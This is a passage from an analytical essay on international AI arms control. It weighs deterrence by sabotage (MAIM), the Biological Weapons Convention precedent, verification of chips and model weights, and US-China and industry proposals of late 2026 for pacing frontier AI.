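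Delaney also estimates how likely MAIM is to slow American AI development by at least six months. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he sees a 60 per cent chance that China would carry out effective sabotage, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25 per cent

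These are one analyst's judgements, but they show how an outcome that requires several fairly likely steps can still be unlikely. Delaney thinks such a system, once in place, would depend on verification to last, because a state that could not check on its rivals would be tempted to race in secret.

Abecassis would draw the line earlier, at chip factories and large concentrations of computing power, which other countries can watch and disable more easily. The draft halt agreement by Scher and colleagues takes this approach and keeps narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort. The agreement would still involve threats of force, but over sites that both sides could identify.

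Mazarr would instead have the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would also disperse its data centres and strengthen its infrastructure, so that it had less to fear from the other's AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly favours resilience over either winning the race or slowing it. Neither plan needs rollback, because each is meant to make a rival's powerful AI less frightening rather than remove it.

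Promises could help too. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that an adversary might not start a preventive war if it became somewhat more confident that the United States would not use a decisive advantage to crush it. Delaney doubts that anything the United States said beforehand could bind it once it had such an advantage, which is Fearon's commitment problem again. Mazarr's plan is less exposed to this problem because he expects AI to advance gradually and unevenly, without giving any country a sudden monopoly. If he is wrong, resilience might not be enough.

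### Biological weapons: a ban without inspections

Biological weapons are the closest precedent for banning something that is easy to copy and has peaceful uses. A state can regrow a destroyed stockpile from a small frozen culture, and a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons.

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile, keeping only defensive research. The United States had little military need for these weapons because it had nuclear ones. It also had reason to discourage a weapon that far poorer countries could afford. As in Williams's other examples of disarmament, the United States gave up a weapon it no longer valued much.

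The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents for hostile purposes, and to destroy any they have. The convention includes no inspections. The Soviet Union opposed them, and many Western officials thought they could not work. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused or its ally may have a veto.

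The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation that did much of the work. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western governments doubted this but could not disprove it.

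Britain and the United States learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, and Russia agreed to let British and American experts visit suspected sites. The visits ended within a few years, and the experts never got into the main military laboratories.

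The ban also failed to reassure the Soviet Union about the United States, which really had disarmed. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. If a government deleted its model weights, its rivals might likewise not believe that it had.

Even so, the convention turned Nixon's decision into a lasting legal commitment, and nearly every country has since joined. No government now openly claims a right to biological weapons. A state that has them must hide them from most of its own officials, cannot sell them openly, and gets little benefit from threatening to use them. The convention also gave Britain and the United States a legal basis for confronting Moscow once they had evidence. But it could not uncover the Soviet programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, let alone a smaller one. South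 Africa, a member since 1975, ran a secret biological programme in the 1980s while it was also building nuclear bombs. Members tried for years to add inspections, until the United States rejected the draft protocol in 2001.

A similar ban on frontier AI would stop law-abiding companies and make secret use riskier, but it would not prove that any state had complied. It would also be harder to negotiate, because Nixon lost little by giving up biological weapons, whereas governments expect frontier AI to make them richer and stronger. A ban on one use, such as designing pathogens, would require them to give up much less, so it would be closer to the 1972 bargain.

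### Is rollback the wrong thing to want?

Most arms control agreements have not required states to give up a capability. SALT I and New START capped strategic arms, and the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their possession. An AI agreement that capped chips and restricted some uses would therefore be normal diplomacy.

That is a good reason to think useful AI agreements are possible without rollback. Rollback still has value, though, because a cap works only if the other side can tolerate whatever remains below it. The United States could accept a limited number of Soviet missiles, but it might not accept even one copy of a model that could guide a terrorist through making a pandemic virus. Caps also require monitoring, which Daley warns can make an agreement harder to reach.

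The defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn object to the nuclear comparison itself in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, not a weapon, and that it has no counterpart to plutonium or enriched uranium, which a few suppliers could keep from everyone else. They also argue that even a crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises continuously with its performance. They would rely on standards bodies and existing regulators, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, to govern AI.

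A country can run nuclear power stations without making bomb material, but AI has no similar dividing line between civilian and military use (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024).

Horowitz and Kahn are less convincing on chips. They cite smuggling into China and expect Chinese firms to catch up with foreign suppliers, so export controls may well fail to keep AI from spreading. But an inspector can count chips without controlling their supply, and China could agree to declare the chips it makes itself.

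If the value of AI rises continuously, a hidden copy of an old model soon becomes less of a threat, except for tasks such as making a biological weapon, where an old model may be good enough. Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence might give its first owner a lasting advantage, the possibility that most worries supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Standards bodies are good at helping countries that want to cooperate, but have no obvious way to deal with a rival that is hiding a model.

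Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, reject AI arms control altogether. They call it a "category error" to treat AI as a kind of weapon that inspectors can count and cap, because the same model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email with no change that an inspector could see. They say that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the part of the article that makes this argument. They also expect that China would sign an agreement and cheat while the United States obeyed it. Instead, they want Washington to deny its adversaries chips, manufacturing tools, software and expertise.

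Dodge and Hochberg are right that nobody can take an inventory of weights. But they say the same of computing power, which is hard to reconcile with their proposed remedy, export controls. If the United States can track chips well enough to deny them to China, inspectors with access to Chinese data centres should be able to count them at least as well. Dodge and Hochberg also describe how poorly the present controls work, with servers diverted through Singapore and Chinese organisations looking for restricted chips through cloud services. These leaks would undermine an agreement too, but they are no reason to prefer export controls.

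The Soviet biological programme supports their warning about cheating, but the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is evidence against it. The United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the treaty by 1991, while each other's inspectors watched. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a banned missile.

### What governments and companies were discussing in late 2026

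None of the main proposals at the end of 2026 required anyone to give up an existing model. After a September summit, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account said AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

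The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November that this agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks. Because the rule limits how AI is used, it could apply no matter how many copies of a model each country had. But neither country could easily check the other's compliance, because an officer who approves every recommendation within a second looks much like one who considers each carefully in the records.

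The incident channel would lose almost nothing if surrender were impossible, and would probably become more useful. If a stolen model attacked American computers from servers in China, the Chinese government could use the channel to quickly deny responsibility and offer to help shut the servers down. Washington might not believe the denial, but both governments would have something to check before they retaliated. The channel could also help them tell an accident at a data centre from sabotage.

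Two leading AI companies announced plans to pace development on 30 November. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and Brockman suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

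Such limits could work without rollback only if developers stopped before reaching them. A company that exceeded a limit could withdraw the model from sale but could not prove that it had deleted every copy, so the limit would have to be well below the level considered dangerous. Perplexity is useful here because developers can track it during training. But Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objects, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), that it misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He expects a perplexity limit to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. A company could then stay within the limit while considerably raising a model's abilities in later training, much as Moonshot AI raised those of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

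Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller experiments continue. A delay does not depend on rollback, since the model does not exist yet. But this one is temporary and covers only one company. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A longer pause would need the other leading developers to agree, and governments could verify it by monitoring the chips.
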